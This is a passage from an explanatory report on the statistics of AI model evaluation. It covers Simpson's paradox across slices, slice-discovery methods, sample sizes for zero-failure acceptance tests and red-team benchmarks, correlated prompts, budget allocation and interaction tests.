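| Model A | 1 of 100 (1%) | 180 of 900 (20%) | 181 of 1,000 (18.1%) |
| Model B | 18 of 900 (2%) | 25 of 100 (25%) | 43 of 1,000 (4.3%) |

Model A has the lower failure rate on both easy and hard cases, but its overall rate is more than four times as high. This is Simpson's paradox. It arises because 90% of model A's cases were hard, compared with 10% of model B's. (We can treat the percentages as true rates here. In a real test, gaps this small on 100 cases could easily be chance.)

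The reversal disappears if both models get the same weights, whatever those weights are. Writing $p_k^A$ and $p_k^B$ for their failure rates in slice $k$,

$$\sum_k w_k\,p_k^A-\sum_k w_k\,p_k^B=\sum_k w_k\,(p_k^A-p_k^B),$$

which is negative whenever model A is better in every slice. With equal weights, for example, model A scores 10.5% and model B 13.5%. Evaluators should watch for the paradox when testers write harder prompts for a newer model, or when a company compares failure rates in live traffic from different users.

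Even when the mix of cases stays the same, gains and losses can cancel out. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examined whether training a language model to be less biased on one attribute made it more biased on others. The aggregate results showed no such effect, but in ambiguous contexts the models got significantly worse on physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability. The paper describes this as an instance of Simpson's paradox.

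If each model is better at something, the ranking can depend on which weights are chosen, even when every model gets the same ones. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) found that 29.5% of model pairs swapped places between science questions and questions on art and sports. In *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026), a study of a public leaderboard, none of eight Claude models made the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for one category of prompts.

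*FormInv* (2026), which tests models on reworded maths problems, shows how a single weight can decide which model ranks higher. When the rewording changed the order of a comparison, GPT-4o failed 0% of the time and Claude Sonnet 16.7%. When it spelled out a definition, GPT-4o failed 10% of the time and Sonnet 6%. If these were the only two slices, Sonnet would have the lower average failure rate only if the comparison problems got less than about 19% of the weight. The paper advises caution about its most extreme reversals, which involve families of only 24 and 26 problems.

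### Slices found by searching the errors

Nobody can list every weakness in advance, so slice discovery methods search a model's errors for groups of cases that have something in common. Eyuboglu and colleagues' method, Domino, first converts each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images and for text that describes them. It then sorts the images into clusters whose members are alike both in content and in how the model handled them. Finally, it finds the phrase whose embedding best matches each cluster.

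The clustering step chooses clusters to maximise

$$\sum_i \log \sum_j P(S_j)\,P(z_i\mid S_j)\,P(y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma},$$

where $S_j$ is cluster $j$, $z_i$ is image $i$'s embedding, $y_i$ its correct label and $\hat y_i$ the model's answer. A higher $\gamma$ puts more emphasis on grouping the same kind of error and less on grouping images that look alike. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, in *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, applied the method to a widely used image classifier that sometimes failed to recognise cars. One of the clusters consisted mostly of photos taken from inside the car.

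Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 tests with known weaknesses to measure how much Domino misses. In one, they trained a necktie detector on photos in which people with ties usually wore glasses. The model correctly recognised the absence of a tie 99.1% of the time overall, but only 51.9% for people with glasses. Domino found that weakness. Across all 1,235 tests, it found 36% of the planted slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. The team warns that such tools could give a false sense of security.

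Human help can make the search for slices more efficient. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) studied errors in detecting toxic comments. Its method repeatedly selects the errors whose membership in a slice is least certain, and a person judges whether they belong. For several slices, the method reached competitive accuracy with 2% to 10% of the available labels.

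The groups these methods find can still mislead people. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) ran a controlled study of 15 students with some machine learning experience. Each student looked at 12 groups of photos and described where an object-detection model seemed to do badly, such as on broccoli on pizza. The groups came from Domino, from a similar method called PlaneSpot, or from a random selection of errors. The researchers then collected up to 40 photos that matched each description, whether or not the model had failed on them. They counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower on those photos than on that type of object in general.

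Of the 136 descriptions with enough matching photos to check, 51% were correct. Descriptions were correct 73% of the time for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors, and only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. How well a description fitted the group did not predict whether it was correct. Even when it fitted at least 15 of the 20 photos shown, it was correct only 60% of the time.

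Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the methods look for errors and may leave out similar photos that the model got right. For example, if a model fails on ten of 100 snowy photos, a search might return just those ten. Someone who saw only that coherent group could wrongly conclude that the model can't handle snow.

### Why a discovered slice needs fresh data

As with the worst observed slice, part of a discovered slice's bad result is probably due to chance. Repantis and colleagues searched 34 properties of questions in a public benchmark and selected one with a 36-point gap in error rates. On separate questions, the gap was only five points. They note that this drop is expected if the search exaggerated the gap, although it doesn't prove that the true gap is zero.

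A discovered slice should therefore not block acceptance based on the data that revealed it. The evaluator should describe the slice in writing, then collect and test new cases that fit the description, not cases that merely resemble the original failures. Because this second test covers one slice chosen in advance, it needs no multiplicity correction. Five failures in 50 new prompts would be enough to block acceptance, compared with seven under the Bonferroni correction in a search through 40 slices of that size.

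There is an exception for failures so serious that one is too many. If a model has given someone a working recipe for a nerve agent, the evaluator doesn't need fresh data to know that this can happen, only to estimate how often it does. For less extreme but still serious harms, it seems reasonable to delay a release while the second test runs.

### Subsets where better models do worse

Salaudeen and colleagues found their concealed failures by training up to 4,200 models per dataset and measuring each one's accuracy in the setting it was trained for. Their method, OODSelect, then looked through cases from a new setting for a subset on which that accuracy predicted poor performance. For a subset of size $S$, it solves

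$$\min_{s}\ \mathrm{corr}\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{old}},\,\mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}}(s)\big)\quad\text{with}\quad \sum_j s_j=S,$$

where $s_j$ is 1 if the subset includes case $j$ and 0 otherwise, and the correlation is taken across models. There are far too many subsets to check one by one, so the method lets $s_j$ take values between 0 and 1 and improves them gradually.

The table gives the largest subset in each dataset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

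| Test in the new setting | Cases | Largest subset | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 75% |
| Toxic comments (CivilComments) | 52,823 | 25,000 | 50% |
| Tumours in tissue slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 40% |
| Objects in another photo collection (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tumours in tissue slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 25% |
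| Wildlife at another camera location | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Objects in sketches (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over all patients and −0.60 in the subset. MIT EECS took its range of 6% to 75% from these shares, but its wording is stronger than the table supports. The negative correlation means that models that did better overall tended to do worse on the subset, not that the best model came last.

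With so many possible subsets, a search could find such a pattern by chance. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore checked for it in models they had not used in the search. The pattern appeared again, though less strongly in models with different architectures. Random subsets kept the usual positive correlation. The most frequently misclassified cases had a correlation near zero, so the subsets found by the search were not simply the hardest cases. The pattern did not appear in vision-language models used without further training, but those models may already have been trained on the data from both settings.

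These checks used new models but the same patients. They make it unlikely that the pattern was a quirk of the original models, but don't show that it would recur in new patients. Testing that would require a description of who belongs to the subset, which is hard to give because even the clearest differences between the subset and the full set of patients are modest. For example, 68% of the X-ray subset had a condition in the category "Pleural Other", compared with 61% of all the patients. An evaluator can't use OODSelect's subsets in an acceptance rule for future cases until someone works out how to recognise new members.

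### When a gap is not a defect

A real difference between slices can arise without any fault in the model. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that even a model that makes the best possible predictions will generally perform differently across groups, because groups can have different shares of cases that are hard to predict from the available information.

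Suppose the best possible diagnostic model errs on 1% of clear cases and 20% of ambiguous ones. Its error rate is 2.9% in a group where 10% of cases are ambiguous, and 10.5% in a group where half are. Since no model can do better for either group, the only way to satisfy a rule requiring equal error rates is to make the model worse for the first group.

Pfohl and colleagues propose a weighted comparison to identify such cases. The evaluator reweights the whole population to have the same mix of cases as the group, then compares its error rate with the group's. If the gap disappears, the different mix of cases explains it. They tried this on US census data, with models that predicted income and public health insurance coverage. Differences in recorded characteristics explained more of the gaps between racial and ethnic groups for income than for insurance.

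The method can also make a bad model look acceptable. If a model erred on 40% of ambiguous cases in both groups, twice the unavoidable rate, the reweighted gap would still be zero. The comparison can't show whether the ambiguous cases are inherently hard or the model is bad at them. It may also be misleading if the data are unrepresentative, for instance because some patients never reached the hospital.

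This objection is strongest against rules that require equal performance. A worst-slice criterion only requires each slice to meet a limit, although the limit may be unattainable where the cases are inherently uncertain. The objection applies more to a monitor that has to guess a user's intentions from an ambiguous message than to a model that should refuse clearly harmful requests, where nothing about the task makes some failures unavoidable. Even when an error is unavoidable, it can do unacceptable harm, and the developer may have to restrict the system's use in that slice.

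### What to fix in writing before the run

The way to prevent convenient choices is to make them before anyone sees the results. Medicine's experience with unplanned subgroup claims is a strong argument for doing so. AI evaluation has fewer settled conventions. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments on a draft of voluntary practices until March 2026, described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". A usable plan would cover at least the following:

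- The claim, the acceptance rule and the limit, including whether the claim covers only the test prompts or future requests too. *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (2024) describes a benchmark for following formatting instructions that never clearly defined its task, and on which two models swapped places depending on the difficulty of the questions.
- A definition of each slice, precise enough that two people would sort a new prompt the same way, with the reason for treating it separately. The plan should also say where to count prompts that fit more than one slice.
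- The weights and where they came from, such as usage data from a particular month.
- The number of cases in each slice, and what happens if there are too few. Repantis and colleagues set minimum group sizes, which excluded a property that applied to 141 of 150 questions because only nine remained for comparison. In an acceptance test, a slice that is too small should count as untested, not as passed.
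- The scoring method, including how to treat unreadable answers, crashes and repeated runs.
- The confidence level and any correction for multiplicity.
- The procedure for slices discovered later, including how many fresh cases to collect and what result would confirm a failure. Repantis and colleagues required the gap on separate questions to point the same way and be at least ten percentage points.
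- A dated record of any changes, with the verdict under both the original and the revised plan.

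## How many test cases each slice needs

After fixing the slices, the evaluator can calculate how many cases each one needs. The simplest calculation assumes that the test produces no failures. It comes from reliability engineering, and *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) lists mechanical and electrical engineering as the fields where it is typically used.

### Tests that allow no failures

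As in the earlier 20-prompt example, $n$ independent prompts without a failure rule out a failure rate $p$ at 95% confidence when a model with that rate would have at most a 5% chance of such a clean run:

$$(1-p)^n\le 0.05\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}.$$

The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is close to −3 and, for small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$. A 5% limit takes 59 clean prompts, a 1% limit takes 299, and a 0.1% limit takes 2,995. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives the last figure as an example for software that reads financial documents.

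Under a pooled criterion, 299 clean prompts spread over all eight families are enough to show that the average failure rate is below 1%. To show that every family's rate is below 1%, the evaluator needs 299 clean prompts per family, or 2,392 in total. A developer who wants to publish a list of the families that passed, with a 5% error allowance for the whole list, needs 505 per family under the Bonferroni correction.

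These sample sizes don't account for the chance that a good model fails the test. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.5% in every family, half the limit. The chance of seeing no failures in 299 prompts is then only 22% for a single family ($0.995^{299}$) and about six in a million for all eight. This model would therefore almost certainly fail a test that requires no failures in all 2,392 prompts.

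### Allowing some failures

The remedy is to allow a few failures and test more cases. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests software that controls a simulated robot, calculates how many runs are needed to show with 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. The test needs 45 runs if no failures are allowed, 77 if one is allowed, 105 if two are and 132 if three are.

The table does the same for the eight families, with a 1% limit and 95% confidence. In each row, a family exactly at the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing. The last two columns assume a true failure rate of 0.5% in every family.

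| Failures allowed per family | Prompts per family | Chance that one family passes | Chance that all eight pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | below 0.001% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% | 0.2% |
| 12 | 1,941 | 82% | 20% |
| 32 | 4,300 | 99% | 90% |

The last row is a usable plan, but it takes 34,400 prompts. A pooled test with the same 90% chance of accepting this model takes about 2,550 prompts and allows 17 failures. Showing that the model passes in each of the eight families therefore takes more than 13 times as many prompts as showing that its average is good, even though there are only eight families.

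A safer model needs far fewer test prompts. If the true rate were 0.1% in every family, the plan that allows up to three failures in 773 prompts per family, or 6,184 prompts in all, would accept the model 94% of the time. The developer therefore needs a rough idea of the failure rate before choosing a plan, perhaps from a small pilot whose results don't count towards the verdict.

The evaluator also has to choose the row in advance. Suppose someone runs 299 prompts, sees one failure, and adds 174 more to reach the 473 that a plan allowing one failure requires. Under this procedure, a family exactly at the limit would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, because it gets two chances. Evaluators who want to keep adding prompts can use a method that allows it, such as the betting approach of Zhou and colleagues.

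### Why every slice needs more power than the whole test

The total number of test cases grows by more than a factor of eight because Berger's rule reduces power by requiring every family to pass. With eight independent families and 90% power in each, overall power is 43% ($0.9^8$). Reaching 90% overall requires 98.7% power in each family ($0.9^{1/8}$).

Correlated results reduce that loss. *Multiple Co-primary Endpoints*, a 2007 paper by a drug-industry team (Offen, Chuang-Stein and colleagues), calculates the reduction for trials that must succeed on every primary outcome. With four outcomes at 80% power each, a trial succeeds on all of them 41% of the time if they are independent and 66% of the time if their correlation is 0.8. A trial with nine outcomes needs 96% more patients than a trial with one if the outcomes are independent, but 48% more if their correlation is 0.8. In the team's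 experience, real correlations range from about 0.2 to 0.8.

AI evaluators probably can't count on this relief. The outcomes in a trial are correlated because they come from the same patients, whereas each task family has its own prompts. A weakness that affects two families raises both true failure rates, but it doesn't make lucky draws of prompts more likely to occur in both at once. Unless the families share templates or a faulty grader, the figures for independent results are the right ones for planning.

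### What a clean red-team benchmark establishes

Published safety benchmarks are much smaller than these plans. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated what they can establish about harmful outputs. Kaur compares two hypotheses: that the model's harm rate is some elevated value $p$, or that it is half of that, which counts as acceptable. After $n$ prompts without a harmful output, the likelihood ratio is

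$$\Lambda=\left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^{n}.$$

Multiplying the prior odds that the model is unsafe by $\Lambda$ gives the new odds. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the elevated rate is 1%, a clean result on AdvBench divides the odds by about 14, which is substantial evidence. The same result is weaker evidence if the elevated rate is 0.1%, because $\Lambda$ is then 0.77, and someone who started with a 50% probability that the model is unsafe would move only to about 43%.

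Solving for $n$ gives the number of prompts needed for any chosen strength of evidence $\tau$:

$$n\ge\frac{\ln\tau}{\ln\big[(1-p)/(1-p/2)\big]}\approx\frac{2\ln(1/\tau)}{p}.$$

At a 1% rate, halving the odds that the model is unsafe takes 138 clean prompts, and dividing them by ten takes 458. Kaur bases the choice of $\tau$ on how bad each kind of mistake would be. A regulator who starts at even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay should want the odds divided by 100. That takes 915 clean prompts at a rate of 1%, 9,204 at 0.1% and 92,097 at 0.01%.

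Kaur also finds that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single harmful output. With 520 prompts, this happens when the elevated rate is above about 0.13%. At an elevated rate of 1%, for example, an unsafe model would produce about five harmful outputs and an acceptable one would produce two or three, so seeing only one favours the acceptable hypothesis. Below 0.13%, a single harmful output is stronger evidence than a clean result, and at 0.01% it provides about 26 times as much evidence, measured in bits.

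### Comparing two models is harder than certifying one

Safety reports often claim that a new model is safer than the last one. Kaur estimated the power of eight evaluation suites to detect a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. Power ranged from 14.9% to 59.3%, and reaching 80% would take 3,679 prompts for each model, or 4,670 with a two-sided test. Certifying that one model's rate is below 1% takes only 299 prompts if none fails. The table shows four of the suites, and its last two columns apply the zero-failure formula.

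| Suite | Prompts | Power to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5% | Upper bound after a clean run | Chance that a model at 0.5% has a clean run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% | 1.2% | 29% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% | 0.75% | 13% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% | 0.57% | 7% |
| SafetyBench (subset) | 2,100 | 59.3% | 0.14% | below 0.01% |

Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks are adequate for harms that occur about 1% of the time, but the last column suggests they are less adequate than that. A clean run on AdvBench would be good evidence, but a model at the acceptable harm rate would produce one only 7% of the time. The power figures depend only on the number of prompts and on harm rates that Kaur assumed, so they don't rank the suites by quality. XSTest measures how often models refuse harmless requests, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test.

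The 3,679 figure also assumes that each model gets its own prompts. Giving both models the same prompts removes some of the noise, because a hard prompt tends to be hard for both. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing the difference on each question. The number of questions needed is then

$$n=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,\mathrm{Var}(D)}{\delta^2},$$

where $D$ is the difference between the two models' scores on a question, $\delta$ is the average difference worth detecting, and the two $z$ values come from the normal curve (1.96 and 0.84 for a 5% two-sided test with 80% power). In Miller's example, detecting a three-point difference takes about 970 questions.

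Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found that across 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard, the paired test typically needed less than half as many questions as the unpaired formula. The saving depends on how strongly the two models' results are correlated. A correlation of 0.5 would cut Kaur's 3,679 to roughly 1,840. Kotawala also found that three of five common calculation methods give half the correct number if the user applies the usual correction for pairing to their output. In one example, the result was 515 questions instead of 1,028.

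### Harms too rare for any benchmark

Kaur's formula also gives the lowest rate at which a benchmark of a given size can provide useful evidence. If an evaluator can run at most 100,000 independent prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds that the model has the elevated rate when that rate is below about 0.0014%, or one in 72,000. Kaur argues that for harms this rare, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence. The 100,000 limit is an assumption, and with ten times as many prompts the boundary would be one in 720,000. It is unclear which harms fall below the boundary, because few people have measured how often models produce the most dangerous outputs.

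A more sensitive grader can help because counting borderline responses raises the measured rate, and skilled attackers can help too. Suppose a red-team campaign succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. A single failed campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine, as much as roughly 4,400 clean prompts would at a 0.1% rate. If the campaign also succeeded 85% of the time against acceptable models, five failed campaigns would provide less evidence than that one. Evaluators therefore need to measure the success rate on a model known to be unsafe and estimate it for an acceptable one. They should count the whole campaign as one trial, since an expert who sends 100 probes chooses each one based on the result of the last.

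For ordinary software, mathematical proof can also reduce the number of tests needed. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that certifying a failure rate of one in a billion by testing alone takes about three billion runs without a failure. If a proof shows that the program is safe on 99% of inputs, testing the other 1% takes only a hundredth as many runs. Proving that any large share of inputs is safe is much harder for language models because they accept open-ended requests.

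Adding more prompts doesn't make up for testing the wrong ones. Kaur compared the prompts in two benchmarks to 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as they were to the queries. Those queries came mostly from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show how well the benchmarks represent real attacks.

### Splitting a benchmark by category

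The SafetyBench subset has seven categories of 300 questions each. A category is just large enough to certify a 1% limit if the model has no failures in it, so all seven pass only if the model gets through all 2,100 questions without a failure. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, would do that only 12% of the time.

Splitting the subset into categories weakens comparisons between models even more. The power to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5% is 59% for the whole subset but only about 16% for a single category. Reaching 80% power in each of the seven categories would require 25,753 questions per model, and the evaluator would still detect the improvement in all seven only 21% of the time. A developer with a suite of this size can reasonably make a claim about the average and publish the category results with confidence bounds, but can seldom say which categories improved.

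### Prompts that share a template

All of these calculations assume that each prompt provides independent information. Test writers often produce prompts by filling in a template or rewording an earlier prompt, so a model that fails on one version will probably fail on others. Let $m$ be the number of prompts per template, $\sigma^2$ the variance of a single result and $\rho$ the correlation between two results from the same template. The variance of a template's total is

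$$m\sigma^2+m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2=m\sigma^2\,[1+(m-1)\rho].$$

Statisticians call the factor in brackets the **design effect**. Dividing the number of prompts by it gives the effective sample size. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, so 50 prompts count as about 14 independent ones.

In the eight-family example, families B to H had no failures in 50 prompts each, which gave an upper bound of 5.8% on each family's failure rate. If each family came from five such templates, using 14 as the sample size would raise the bound to about 20%, which is too pessimistic here. Kaur warns that the design effect describes variances and is only a rough guide to the chance of seeing no failures. A beta-binomial model, in which each template has its own failure rate, gives a bound of about 13%. Under the same model, certifying a 1% limit takes 700 prompts from 70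 templates without a failure, compared with 299 independent prompts. If family A's four failures all came from one template, they might amount to little more than one independent failure.

Measured correlations vary widely. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, collected 20 responses to each of 120 prompts. The correlation between responses to the same prompt was 0.26, which made the 2,400 responses equivalent to about 407 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, generated about 45 questions from each of its rules and found an average correlation of 0.90 between questions from the same rule. The whole benchmark was equivalent to about 130 independent questions. Accounting for this raised the margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points, so three leading models that had scored within a point of each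 other were statistically indistinguishable.

Safety benchmarks are especially prone to this problem because they often contain many prompts written around a known vulnerability. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025) grouped the prompts in four adversarial tests by similarity of meaning and found that the usual approach overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. Kotawala found that when questions were treated as independent, four of nine gaps between neighbouring models on a leaderboard were too small to resolve with 12,032 questions. Allowing for correlation within each subject raised that to six.

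Adding more prompts to the same templates soon stops helping. As the number of prompts per template, $m$, grows, a template's effective sample size approaches $1/\rho$, so with a correlation $\rho$ of 0.3, a template provides no more information than about three independent prompts. Fifty templates with one prompt each therefore give a much larger effective sample size than five templates with ten prompts each.

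Running the same prompt repeatedly has the same limit. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate each item ten times and found that the ten ratings carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Repeats do help measure how a model behaves on a particular prompt. In a simple example from Miller, where question difficulty is spread evenly, answering each question twice cuts the variance of the overall score by a third, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds.

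Readers can make these corrections only if developers report the right counts. Kaur gives the example of the model card for Claude 2, a 2023 Anthropic model, which reports a harmful response on four of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt but did not say how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers can therefore estimate the share of prompts that can produce a harmful response, but not the share of responses that are harmful.

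### Choosing error bars for a small slice

An acceptance rule meant to keep the risk of false acceptance at or below 5% should use the exact method, which produced the 299, although other methods can be better for estimating a failure rate. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova recommend the Wilson interval, an approximation that works well on small samples, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely. They consider the exact interval wider than necessary. But with no failures, a one-sided Wilson bound would certify a 1% limit after 268 prompts, and a model with a true failure rate of exactly 1% would pass that test 6.8% of the time. The Bayesian interval requires 298 prompts, almost the same as the exact method.

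For clustered questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each cluster gave reliable intervals at every sample size they tried. The standard correction for clustering did badly on small samples. For larger benchmarks, NIST recommends a related approach, generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each question's difficulty along with each tested model's ability. In tests on 22 models and three benchmarks, this approach measured uncertainty more efficiently than simple averages.

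### Dividing a fixed budget among slices

How to divide a limited number of prompts depends on the acceptance rule. If every slice must pass, each slice's limit determines its sample size. A developer might set a failure limit of 0.1% for help with biological weapons, 1% for help with cyberattacks and 5% for insults. The biological weapons slice then needs at least 2,995 prompts with no failures, the cyberattack slice 299 and the insult slice 59, so an equal split would give far too many prompts to insults.

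Under a pooled criterion, the goal is to estimate the average precisely. If slice $k$ has weight $w_k$, $n_k$ prompts and a standard deviation of $S_k$ between results, the variance of the weighted average is $\sum_k w_k^2S_k^2/n_k$. For a fixed total, it is lowest when one more prompt would reduce it by the same amount in every slice. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) derives the result,

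$$\frac{w_k^2S_k^2}{n_k^2}=\text{constant}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n_k\propto w_kS_k .$$

This rule, Neyman allocation, gives more prompts to slices that have more weight or vary more. For pass/fail results, $S_k=\sqrt{p_k(1-p_k)}$. If family A fails 8% of the time and the other seven fail 1% of the time, the best split of 400 prompts gives A about 112 and the others about 41 each. That cuts the variance of the average by 18% compared with an equal split. It also makes the other families harder to certify, because the upper bound on their failure rate after a run with no failures rises from 5.8% to 7%.

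However, the evaluator has to know the failure rates in advance. A family with no failures in a small pilot would have an estimated standard deviation of zero and would get no more prompts. *TS-Neyman* (2026) also warns of the opposite error, giving too many prompts to a slice that looked variable by chance. Its method allocates prompts using a randomly drawn plausible value for each slice's variance, so that uncertain slices keep receiving prompts. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) used a smaller model to predict which questions would be most informative about a larger one, and reduced the average squared error by about 16% compared with random sampling. When evaluators know little about where the differences lie, dividing prompts in proportion to the weights is a safe choice. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) proves that in the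 worst case, no adaptive method improves on it by more than a constant factor.

Searching for failures calls for a different split again. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) ran 50 trials from a set of 824, shifting towards scenarios that had already produced serious failures. It found 3.46 times as many failures, weighted by impact, as an equal split did. The evaluator should hold back some trials, because any slice discovered this way has to be tested on fresh cases. For an acceptance decision, it seems sensible to run each slice's minimum sample first and use the remaining trials for searching.

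Testing a small slice takes a very large sample if prompts are drawn at random from real traffic. If a group of users accounts for 1% of requests, collecting 299 of their prompts takes about 29,900 prompts in all. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) describes this as 100 times the number needed to audit the group on its own. Deliberately collecting prompts from that group avoids most of the extra sampling.

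Some slices will remain too small whatever the evaluator does. *KAISEN* (2026), which audits models that predict medical risk, found that even 8,000 patients per group would give 73% power to detect a five-point gap in error rates. All 78 of its groups were smaller than that, with a median of 308 patients. The smallest group, uninsured Black patients, had 30. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends treating such groups as unresolved and looking for other evidence, such as which features the model uses and how people apply its decisions.

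## Testing whether slices really differ

If family A really is worse than the other seven families, the developer should find out why and fix it, but that effort is wasted if its four failures were bad luck. Many researchers try to settle such questions by testing each slice separately and noting which results are significant. This method is wrong and often leads them to report differences that don't exist.

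### Significant in one slice but not in another

A developer adds a safeguard to a model and tests it in English and Swahili, using 400 prompts without the safeguard and 400 with it in each language. Harmful responses fall from 10% to 5% in English, which is statistically significant (p = 0.007), and from 10% to 7% in Swahili, which is not (p = 0.13). These two tests don't show that the safeguard works better in English than in Swahili, because each compares one language's reduction with zero. The reductions differ by two percentage points, and a gap at least that large would occur 46% of the time if the safeguard worked equally well in both languages.

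*The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”* (Gelman, 2005) gives a simple example of the error. One experiment estimates an effect of 25 and another an effect of 10, each with a standard error of 10. The first is clearly significant and the second is not. The difference between them is 15, with a standard error of 14, so it could easily be chance. The same problem can arise when the p-values are far apart. *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) compares a p-value of 0.005, which most researchers consider very strong evidence, with one of 0.2, which most would ignore. If they came from two identical experiments, the results would be only about 1.1 standard errors apart.

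Testing each slice separately can suggest that slices differ when the effect is the same in both. Matthews and Altman, in *Interaction 2*, describe a trial of steroids given to pregnant women to prevent breathing problems in their newborns. Among women with pre-eclampsia, a complication involving high blood pressure, the steroids cut the rate of breathing problems by 6.1 percentage points (p = 0.57). Among the other women, they cut it by 6.2 points (p = 0.021). The p-values differ because the trial had only 66 women with pre-eclampsia and 529 without it. Similarly, a safeguard can seem not to work in a language because the developer tested few prompts in it.

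### The interaction test

The correct method is to test the difference directly. If $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the estimated effects in two slices, the interaction test divides their difference by its standard error:

$$z=\frac{d_1-d_2}{\sqrt{SE_1^2+SE_2^2}} .$$

A $z$ value beyond about 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 5% level. For the safeguard, the reductions are 5 and 3 points with standard errors of 1.85 and 1.97, so $z$ is 0.74. The same formula can compare two failure rates instead of two reductions.

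Altman and Bland (2003), in *Interaction revisited*, apply the interaction test to trials of hormone replacement therapy. The treatment reduced the risk of fractures by 33% in women under 60 (p = 0.03) and by 12% in older women (p = 0.22). The interaction test, calculated on the logarithms of the risk ratios, gives p = 0.2. They conclude that there is no good evidence that the effect differs between the two age groups.

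They also warn against judging a difference by whether two confidence intervals overlap. Estimates of 0 and 3, each with a standard error of 1, have overlapping 95% intervals but differ significantly (p = 0.03). The formula requires large samples and independent estimates, so an evaluator should compare family A with the other seven families rather than with a total that includes A. If the Swahili prompts are translations of the English ones, the two estimates aren't independent either, and the evaluator should compare the results prompt by prompt.

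An interaction test can be inconclusive. *Interaction analysis of subgroup effects in randomized trials* (Fingerhut, Uranues and colleagues, 2024) re-examined a trial of a patch to prevent leaks after pancreatic surgery. When surgeons closed the pancreas by hand, 10.0% of patients with the patch had a leak, compared with 26.2% of those without it (p = 0.014). When they used staples, the rate was 21.1% in both groups. The team's interaction test gave p = 0.034, while applying the formula above to the published rates gives about 0.07. Neither meets the cut-off of 0.025 that the team set to allow for multiple comparisons, and they say a new trial should test the finding.

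### Many slices at once

Cochran's Q extends the test to any number of slices. It measures how far each slice's result lies from the average, relative to its sampling error. The related index I-squared estimates what share of the variation between slices is real:

$$Q=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{(\hat p_k-\bar p)^2}{SE_k^2},\qquad I^2=\max\left(0,\ \frac{Q-(K-1)}{Q}\right).$$

Here $\hat p_k$ is the observed failure rate in slice $k$, $K$ is the number of slices, and $\bar p$ is an average of the observed rates that gives more weight to the more precise estimates. If every slice has the same true rate, $Q$ is about $K-1$ on average and approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $K-1$ degrees of freedom. The evaluator uses this distribution to get a p-value.

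Suppose four slices of 50 prompts have two, two, three and seven failures, or 4%, 4%, 6% and 14%. The average is 7%, and a slice of 50 prompts with a true rate of 7% has a standard error of 3.6 points. The squared distances from the average are 9, 9, 1 and 49, which add up to 68. Dividing by $3.6^2$ gives a $Q$ of 5.2. The table compares this with a test that finds the same four failure rates using four times as many prompts.

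| Prompts per slice | Q | p-value | I-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.2 | 0.16 | 43% |
| 200 | 20.9 | 0.0001 | 86% |

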